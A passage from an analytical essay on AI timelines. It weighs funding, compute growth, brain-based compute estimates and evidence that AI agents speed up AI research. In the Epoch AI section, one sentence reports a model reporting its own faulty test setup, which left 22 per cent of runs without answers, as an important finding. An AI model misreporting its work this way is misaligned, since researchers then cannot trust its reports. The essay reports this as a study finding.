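A sceptic who expects a permanent cut and thinks two discoveries are missing can therefore defend a timeline of decades. But this argument relies on a forecast about investors, who could leave for reasons besides the limits of language models. The forecast also has to be extreme, because even with a ten-year winter, the chance of one discovery within 20 years is 70 per cent.

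An 80 per cent fall in funding might not cut the rate of discovery by as much. Most of today's money doesn't pay for the search for a successor, so much of it could disappear without directly affecting the people searching. Researchers also had good ideas during the earlier AI winters. LeCun built the convolutional network around the start of the second, and in 1997, when neural networks were still unfashionable, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network that later became a standard tool for translation and speech. For years afterwards, the field lacked fast enough computers and enough data to show what these ideas could do.

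Those would be less scarce after a bust today, because the chips and many of the people who know how to use them would still be around. Published papers would survive, and so would open models, which anyone with a copy can keep running. Secret results might be lost. If SSI closed without publishing anything, only its researchers would know what they had learned.

Some of the funding would survive too. Government agencies paid for much of the early research, so a few officials could end most of it. According to Rosenberg and Kotite, OpenAI and Anthropic now have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. Customers who use a model to write software won't stop just because it has failed to become an AGI. The largest technology companies also earn money from advertising, shopping and cloud computing. A start-up that has already received its money can outlast a short panic. If AMI received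 all of its $1.03 billion and spent $200 million a year, it could last about five years. The Leonis Capital report predicts that different types of investor will back different neolabs, not that funding will collapse completely.

### When spending stops growing so fast

Even without a bust, spending can't keep growing at the present rate. Capital spending by the four large companies was $376 billion in 2025, so a 2026 total of $699 billion would be an 86 per cent increase. Four more years of such growth would bring it to about $8.3 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current US GDP. Some forecasters therefore expect growth in AI compute to slow around then to the rate that better chips allow, unless AI has become valuable enough to justify the expense.

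They conclude that an important advance is more likely in a given year before about 2030 than in a given year after it. Suppose that each doubling of compute has a 10 per cent chance of leading to the missing method. If compute triples each year until the end of 2030, the chance of finding the method is about 15 per cent a year, or 49 per cent over the four years. If compute then doubles only every two years, the chance falls to 5 per cent a year. If the method has not been found by the start of 2031, there is then a 35 per cent chance that finding it will take at least another 20 years, compared with under 4 per cent if compute had kept tripling.

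This argument implies that a breakthrough is most likely in the next few years, although people who bring up the limits of language models usually want to show that dangerous AI is far off. If those years pass without a breakthrough, the sceptics' much longer timelines become reasonable.

The calculation also assumes that discoveries depend on how fast compute grows. They might depend instead on how many experiments researchers can run in a year, and a field that spent a steady trillion dollars a year could run an enormous number. In that case, the annual chance of a discovery need not fall when growth slows. The transformer is evidence for this view, since its inventors trained the original models on a single machine with eight chips, and the largest model took three and a half days. But it took several more years and far more compute for researchers to learn how important the discovery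 was.

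## What chips, people and data a successor would inherit

Premise (4) is that turning a successor into a powerful system will take decades after somebody finds it. The last such case, the transformer, took about five years. Google's researchers published it in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, and GPT-4, in 2023, were also five years apart.

The makers of language models now have chips and data on an enormous scale. A sceptic can point out that the convolutional network waited more than twenty years for the chips and data needed to show how well it worked, but that was before this supply existed. Premise (4) therefore depends on how much of what the makers have would suit a different method.

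### Where the five years went

Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, which the industry has now done. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes much the same point about the years from GPT to GPT-4. Companies had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts, and they wouldn't have to do either again for a successor.

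The biggest of the original transformers took about 2 × 10^19 arithmetic operations to train. GPT-4 took roughly a million times as many, about 2 × 10^25, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI didn't have the money or the machines for that much computation in 2017. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and then built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, which Microsoft announced in 2020.

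But part of the five years was spent learning what the method could do. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 later showed that a network trained only to predict text could do many jobs nobody had trained it for. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and OpenAI spent some of that time working out how to train models on human feedback. Extra chips would not have helped much with that, and the developers of a successor will have surprises of their own to work through. If half of the five years was spent this way, which is only a guess, a ready-made data centre would cut the wait to two or three years.

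### Chips

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity would grow almost 120-fold in four years. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 but has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year.

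At 2.5-fold annual growth, 60 per cent of the world's computing capacity is less than a year old, and at 3.3-fold growth 70 per cent is. A company that wanted to back a successor could therefore give it some of next year's chips without taking any from existing customers.

But the new chips would have customers too. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that used the chips to train something unproven would give up revenue, but perhaps not much. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Spending one per cent of that every quarter for a year would come to almost as much as the $433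 million the company spent in all of 2023.

The chips are also unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. So Ineffable Intelligence, in London, might have to rent American machines to train a very large system.

Whether today's chips would suit a successor depends on how it works. NVIDIA first designed its graphics chips for video games, but they perform the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, which also suits the matrix multiplications in any deep network. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, so it runs on them as efficiently as a language model does. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that several other designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as transformers, and their developers trained them on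 the same kinds of chip. This evidence is biased, because researchers seldom pay to test a design at large scale if it runs badly on the hardware they have.

Newer hardware may suit language models in particular. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while their capacity for plain 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The gap comes from improvements other than arithmetic speed, and a successor that used the chips differently might not benefit from them.

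A successor closely modelled on the brain would probably be the worst fit for AI chips. Each neuron has thousands of connections, many to distant neurons, and AI chips are much slower at passing small messages than at arithmetic. Another commenter gave figures from an AI model without having checked them. They suggest that matching the signalling in one brain would take about 5,000 modern chips, and that a million chips would match only about 50 brains. If they are right, a million chips would need at least seven months to get through thirty years of experience, which is slow by industry standards but still a short time.

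A successor might even need a new kind of chip. Google designed its first AI chip, the TPU, and installed it in its data centres in about 15 months. Producing a new kind of chip in today's quantities would take some years more.

### People and software

The skill of running ten thousand chips as one machine should carry over well to a successor. Engineers have learned to divide a network among machines and to save its state, so that when some chips fail, as happens in any long run, they can restart without losing much work. Very little of this depends on what the network is learning. PyTorch, a free software library that most AI researchers use, works with any deep network.

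A method from outside deep learning would inherit much less. PyTorch's main function is backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. As a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* noted, brains can't do this the way computers do. A successor closer to the brain might therefore need new software from the bottom up, and many engineers' intuitions about training would no longer apply.

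Experience with reinforcement learning may be the most valuable thing that language-model companies could pass on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes reinforcement learning from the first stage of training, which developers judge by "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Anthropic's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only comparisons within a company mean much. Even so, the figures suggest that developers have become good at improving a system by rewarding it, which is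 how David Silver's company hopes to build its whole "superlearner".

But the skill would only partly transfer. Those developers rewarded models that could already read, write code and follow a plan. A system that starts from random behaviour may succeed at a hard task once in a million attempts, and developers have nothing to reward until it does.

### Data

Text is the easiest thing to inherit. Companies have already collected and filtered a large share of what people have written, and a successor that learns from text could use it immediately.

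A successor that learns by practice needs tasks and a way to score them. Language-model companies have built many such tasks, especially in programming and mathematics, where a test or a proof checker can score the answers. Practice on a computer can also be fast. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. But the rules of Go are simple enough for a computer to simulate the game exactly, and nobody has an equally exact simulation of a kitchen or a hospital.

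The world models that LeCun wants would learn largely from video, which is plentiful. Recordings of robots acting on the world are scarce, though V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of them to learn to move objects around on a table. That is a small part of what people can do, so a more ambitious system would presumably need far more recordings.

Suppose a successor to language models needed as much physical experience as a 30-year-old has had, about 10^9 seconds. Ten thousand robots could record that much in 28 hours, but they would all still be beginners. Advanced skills build on basic ones, as cooking does on holding a knife, so developers would have to collect experience, retrain the system and send the robots out again, many times over. Fifty rounds of a month each would take a little over four years, and buying more chips would do little to shorten each round.

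The most direct argument from premise (4) to a timeline of decades is that a machine has to grow up in real time, as a child does, with each year's learning building on the last. One robot might then need twenty or thirty years. It isn't clear why developers would accept this delay, since they can copy what one network has learned into thousands of others. Some knowledge does take a fixed time to acquire. Finding out whether a drug is safe over ten years takes ten years, however clever the researcher. A successor would therefore lack some facts about drugs, but people lack the same facts and can still be dangerous.

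### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so people often use it to guess how much compute a machine would need. A common estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Over 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years, this comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this includes reinforcement learning, and quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less". A reply to the post notes that the largest models may have used more. 10^26 operations is a hundred times the estimate for a brain.

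An H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. The times below are based on that rate.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's first 30 years | 10^24 | 3 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 months |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 10 months |
| A method 1,000 times less efficient than the brain | 10^27 | 8 years |

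With 100,000 chips, each run would take a tenth as long. The same chips could then run about 40,000 copies of the trained system at human speed, if each copy needed 10^15 operations a second and the chips had enough memory.

The figure for the brain is very uncertain, because a synapse isn't an arithmetic unit and the answer depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry matters to thinking. Serious estimates run from about 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, so 30 years of thought would take 10^22 to 10^26 operations. Even the top of that range is no higher than the limit for most of the 2026 Claude models, though some neuroscientists would say the range is too low.

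The calculation also leaves out evolution. A baby starts life with a way of learning that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and no company could afford to simulate that process. Two commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about how much this matters. One thought evolution was too inefficient to be a good guide, and the other replied that evolution also drew on far more data than any single life provides.

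Most of evolution's search corresponds to premise (3), because a developer who already has the method doesn't need to repeat the search. The developer would still need to do some tuning, and each test might require a whole simulated upbringing. According to one of the comments, 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 in 2025, so an upbringing that took 10^24 operations would have cost about $670,000. A thousand of them would have cost $670 million, a little less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a week.

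### Byrnes's estimate

Byrnes expects a successor to need far less compute than today's models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a machine able to found and run a billion-dollar company by itself would need a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. For GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, a thousandth is about 2 × 10^22 operations, which ten H100s could do in about two months. If he is right, a successor would hardly need to inherit any data centres, and tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train one.

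He says the guess comes from his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it. Since he also says nobody knows how the cortex works, the guess deserves little confidence. He has a better argument for the weaker claim that the amount of compute transformers need is a poor guide to what a successor would need. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs and transformers improve at different rates as developers add compute. That also means a successor might need more compute than transformers do.

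Byrnes also thinks it would take very little work to get from a successor that looks irrelevant to one that outthinks people in nearly every field. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years of research over no more than two years, which fifteen people could do. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step.

He reasons that language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A successor that didn't imitate would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and he thinks any obstacle that could stop its progress above the human level would have stopped it earlier. By the time it did something language models can't, its developers would have finished most of the work. They could then add simulated neurons, run them faster or make copies, and if they got stuck, they could search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for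 the brain's remaining tricks.

However, his two years begin only when the method first does something impressive, and he expects that point to be hard to reach. Counting from when a researcher first publishes the basic idea means adding the years the idea spends in obscurity, which was more than twenty for convolutional networks.

### Weaker versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects weaker versions of any successor to come first, because developers seldom find the most efficient form of a method straight away. An inefficient version can still work on a large enough cluster. He gives the example of a method that needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, which is the last row of the table. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could supply that much in about ten months. So he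 expects someone with a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a pattern that would also favour large clusters. Many improvements to AI training help only in large runs, and do little or even make things worse in small ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a design that uses only part of a network at a time might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a run of 10^20 operations, and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If a successor behaved like this, a hobbyist who tried it in a small run might see little advantage.

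Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early versions of a successor with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Byrnes doubts that this would help. He thinks a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat a puzzling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would, and that this habit would get in the way of understanding. Greenblatt answers that people do learn by imitation, and that developers only have to find some way to use the data.

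Another commenter argued that because natural selection works in small steps, the brain's method probably consists of many improvements, perhaps twenty, that were each useful when they appeared. The commenter concluded that developers who had found half of them should already have something that works. A different reader objected that engineers also developed the steam engine in steps, but a copy of a modern one may not run until the last part is in place. That objection applies to people who copy the brain piece by piece, as Byrnes expects, but it applies less to LeCun's approach, which doesn't try to copy the brain.

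Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much compute as by hour 15. Greenblatt thinks a single run makes progress look faster than it is. He estimates that taking a Go program from skilled to strongly superhuman would need 30 to 300 times as much compute.

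He expects slower progress in other fields. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures ability in standard deviations, a unit of how far someone is from the average. In a profession of two million people, someone two standard deviations above the middle ranks about 50,000th, and someone five above is roughly the best. The post estimates, "with huge error bars", that ten times as much compute adds about 1.2. In Greenblatt's Go example, a program climbs from 2 standard deviations above the middle to 7.5. At 1.2 for each tenfold increase, that climb would take

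10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much compute.

Developers wouldn't have to get all of this from chips, because a better algorithm can do the same work with fewer operations. "Effective compute" includes these improvements as if they were extra chips. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year. The table gives the years needed at that pace and at two slower ones. The last row adds a factor of 1,000 in case a successor starts out that much less efficient than the brain.

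| Increase needed | At 15-fold growth a year | At threefold growth | At twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 1.3 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 300 times | 2 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 38,000 times | 4 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 38 million times | 6 years | 16 years | 25 years |

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about nearly everything that happens after the discovery, but neither gives figures that imply a wait of decades at close to the present pace. A sceptic can reach decades by choosing the largest increase and the slowest growth. Growth might be that slow if investors left and nobody bought new chips.

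Even then, twofold growth would be a low estimate, because developers can improve a new method without buying anything. By 2020, about three years after AlphaGo Zero, an open-source project called KataGo had cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of about 40, an average of more than threefold a year.

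## Whether language models can help find what replaces them

Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, assuming that people will do most of the searching. Sceptics who expect it to take decades assume the same. But a language model that never reaches general intelligence could still help those people search faster. Engineers have used computers to design faster computers since the 1970s, and those computers didn't need to understand what they were helping to build. Someone can therefore agree with LeCun or Marcus about what language models lack and still expect these models to bring the next paradigm sooner.

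How much language models can help depends on which parts of the research they can do. The transformer took three kinds of work. Researchers at Google first had to think of building a translation system around attention, a mechanism that lets each word in a passage draw on all the others, without the components earlier systems relied on. They then had to write the code, train different versions and work out why some did badly. Over the following years, thousands of people made the design cheaper and better without replacing it.

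Language models could find a successor by themselves only if they can invent a method, as the Google researchers did. But they could speed up a human search just by running experiments or improving methods people already thought of, since an idea about learning is of little use until someone has tested it and made it work.

### Carrying out experiments

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own.

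In November the company published a second *Research acceleration* report, which estimated how often these agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents finished without help 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

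OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they give the agents, so the rise in success doesn't measure ability alone. Success would rise with the same agents if researchers had learned to hand over easier work, while the figures would understate the improvement if they had started handing over harder work. OpenAI's September report suggests that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which makes it more likely that the figures understate the improvement.

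These results matter for finding a successor to language models because much of the work would be the same, such as noticing when a training run goes wrong. But people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks, along with compute, to become the bottleneck.

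### Improving existing methods

Running more experiments doesn't guarantee more progress. The best public evidence that AI is speeding up progress itself comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and spent about three months studying Anthropic from the inside. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

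Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore a serious estimate by people who saw the data, but a sceptic doesn't have to accept it.

If overall AI progress has doubled in speed, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Better algorithms and more training compute both make models more capable. Suppose the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up. Algorithmic progress must then be three times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice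 as much as compute, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms also takes both labour and compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is roughly four to nine times, rising to about ten because faster researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

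Such reports deserve some suspicion. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. A survey question at OpenAI implies a much lower figure. The median researcher there said they would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60 per cent of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply its output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The calculation is rough, and Anthropic may have better agents, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 shows that researchers' own estimates are weak evidence.

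The doubling also may not measure progress toward a successor. METR used a version of a general index of model ability, which goes up when Claude gets better at the things it already does. In Carlini's analogy, Anthropic may be building its tower twice as fast, but that doesn't produce a rocket. This objection is strong if a successor has to abandon deep learning, but weaker if the successor is a transformer with another stage of training, because someone only trying to improve a language model might then find it.

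### Originating a method

Language models appear to do worst at the work that matters most for making a discovery unaided. In November, METR updated its measurements of AI's research abilities in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR is best known for plotting the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. The update added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

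Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who made that mistake while testing new learning methods could reject the right one.

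The follow-up study in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These results suggest that models would struggle to choose well among thousands of their own ideas.

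Some of these faults look easier to fix than others. A developer can have a model try a thousand times instead of once, but that helps only if there is a way to tell which attempt was best. Epoch mostly studies the AI industry, so a model that fails at Epoch's work might still be able to invent a learning algorithm.

Mathematical results from 2026 give the opposite impression. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement from 2002 about how hard it is to find even approximately good solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. So at least one model has come up with a mathematical object that the experts didn't have, whatever models do at Epoch AI. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst,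 2026) describes Anthropic's release in late November of a proof of a problem that computer scientists have regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP.

Spectacular proofs are a biased sample, because people hear about successes much more than failed attempts. In an interview with Patel before the autumn's proofs, Tao discussed this bias and the view that AI makes papers richer and broader but not deeper. More results also don't necessarily mean more progress. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) tells a story, not meant as a prediction, in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway. But the new construction is harder to dismiss, and sceptics were wrong if they meant that language models can never produce a new idea of any kind.

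### How far mathematics resembles the search

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, criticizes people who make new excuses after each of these results. He calls it a shell game, in which someone names a feat that would change their mind and, when AI achieves it, says that nobody ever doubted it would. The distinction between proving theorems and inventing a learning method isn't that kind of excuse, because Byrnes was already drawing it in the spring, when he pointed out that a successful mathematical system had relied on a proof checker.

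With a proof checker, a model can fail any number of times without misleading anyone. The search for a successor to language models has no such checker and may depend on a new concept. Byrnes mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. They needed a better way to pose the questions, which a proof checker can't recognise. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, discussed with Patel how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough.

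However, a learning method is easier to judge than most concepts, because researchers can build it and see whether it learns. Byrnes thinks that researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results determine how fast the field progresses towards AGI. Toy models take little compute to train, and a computer can score them. If he is right, the search depends heavily on short, checkable programming tasks, the kind of work AI agents do best. This makes it harder for him to argue that agents won't matter much.

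Toy experiments can mislead, as the long neglect of deep networks shows, but the bigger obstacle is deciding what to test. If sceptics agreed on a small task that requires the missing ability and that no current method can do, such as mastering a simple invented branch of mathematics through practice and then building on it, agents could try thousands of learning methods on it. The search would then be much more like mathematics. Judging from METR's results, people would have to design the task. A good test might therefore shorten the search as much as a better model would, even if a sceptic wrote it to show what language models can't do.

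### One more research tool

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes rejects the idea that language models will discover the next paradigm. He expects them to be a helpful research tool, but he doesn't think they are fundamentally different from earlier tools such as the programming library PyTorch or Google's search engine. If he is right, language models hardly affect estimates based on the past rate of discovery, because researchers already had the help of steadily improving tools when they found deep learning and the transformer.

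Byrnes gives no evidence for the comparison beyond his general doubts about language models, and adds that he isn't sure he would care if it were wrong, because he is worried about the world after the new paradigm arrives. He also wrote this in 2025. If METR is right, language models have doubled a leading company's rate of progress within a year, which is already more help than most libraries give. But Byrnes could answer that this was progress on language models, and that nobody has yet used them to find anything resembling his simple core of intelligence.

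Patel has moved much closer to the view that language models have changed the rate of discovery. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Three months of watching AI advance in fields where computers can check the answers changed his mind. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects automated research to produce so much progress in one year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

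In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that language models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He also thinks it is naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. His forecast depends on AI research being enough like mathematics that these gaps don't matter much there. The failures in METR's and Epoch AI's tests are evidence against that, at least for current models, though both organisations mostly tested work that a computer can't score.

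Ege Erdil, who worked with Sevilla on the formula for waiting times, expects a slower change. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He still gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will accelerate its own development so much that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, puts this above 50 per cent, though they agreed that their difference wasn't huge.

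In a 2025 episode of Patel's podcast titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which extra horsepower was only one of many changes, along with new farming, transport, law and finance. By the same reasoning, faster coding may do little to speed up research if choosing problems, getting chips and waiting for experiments take as long as ever.

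### How much a search could shorten

A simple example shows how much those slower parts matter. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of 60 per cent of the work of finding a successor and leaves the other 40 per cent unchanged. Work that used to take a year now takes 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7 years. Research therefore runs about 1.4 times as fast, and a search that would have taken 20 years takes 14. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster,

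speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/s)

The table applies this to the same 20-year search.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 years | 9 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 11 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 10 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |

If AI helps with only 60 per cent of the work, the search still takes eight years even if that part takes no time. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about programming. If the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can't speed up the whole job beyond a fixed limit. One person who replied to Kwa described this happening at work, where a team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

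In the sceptic's best case, researchers must make five discoveries one after another. Even the modest speed-up, to 1.4 times the normal rate, raises their chance of finishing within 20 years from 5 to 16 per cent. If AI did 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

For an effect that large, AI would have to take over much of the work of deciding what to try and recognising success, which is where the studies by METR and Epoch AI found it weakest. Compute would also have to stop limiting experiments. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally, ten times as much labour with the same chips raises the rate of discovery only 3.2-fold, so a 20-year search would still take about six years. The search could go faster if each generation of models helps to build a better one, but if Byrnes is right, the improvements would not extend to the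 abilities the search needs most.

Somebody would also have to use the agents to look for a successor, and the companies with the strongest agents are using most of them to improve language models. This is probably the easiest condition to meet, because start-ups can buy the public versions. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, a company with 50 researchers would spend about $30 million a year. AMI has $1.03 billion and could afford that for decades, so LeCun can use language models to look for their replacement whatever the large companies do.

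## What "long timelines" means now and what it would permit

Whether a 20-year wait for dangerous AI counts as long depends on when you ask. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled in *Rising Tide* that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving in their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30. A 2016 essay used 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was more than 10 per cent. Today, someone who puts that chance at only 10 per cent is on the sceptical side, at least among people who work on AI.

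The philosopher Toby Ord takes up Toner's point in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. He says many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years.

The old "short" timelines and the new "long" ones are about the same number of years, but people drew opposite conclusions from them. In the earlier debate, 10 to 20 years was the reason to start preparing at once, because the preparations might take that long. Someone who hears today that timelines are long may still understand "long" in the older sense and conclude that there is nothing to do yet.

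The change in vocabulary isn't evidence about AI, and it may not have spread far. A reader objected that Toner's essay described only the tech circles she knew. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The reader thought this could mean that the physicists didn't know the latest AI, or that people in AI didn't know how hard physics is.

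### The sceptics' own dates

Well-known researchers who doubt that scaling is enough have mostly given fairly near dates. LeCun said at Davos in January 2025 that he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has milder doubts. He thinks AGI still needs breakthroughs in continual learning, world models and planning, and in January 2026 he put human-level AGI at "five to 10 years" (Fortune, 2026).

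Marcus has been more willing to rule out early dates than to offer a late one. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks included writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

The table turns each forecast into calendar years.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | Forecast |
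|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | January 2025 | A new paradigm for AI architectures emerges | 2028 to 2030 |
| LeCun | April 2026 | People are convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence | By 2031 "at the very best" |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | The next paradigm arrives | Probably 2030 to 2050 |
| Chollet | 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Sutton | 2025 or earlier | Researchers understand intelligence | 25% chance by 2030 |
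| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person, and so becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | Human-level AGI | 2031 to 2036 |
| Marcus | December 2024 | AI can do eight of the ten tasks | Not by the end of 2027 |

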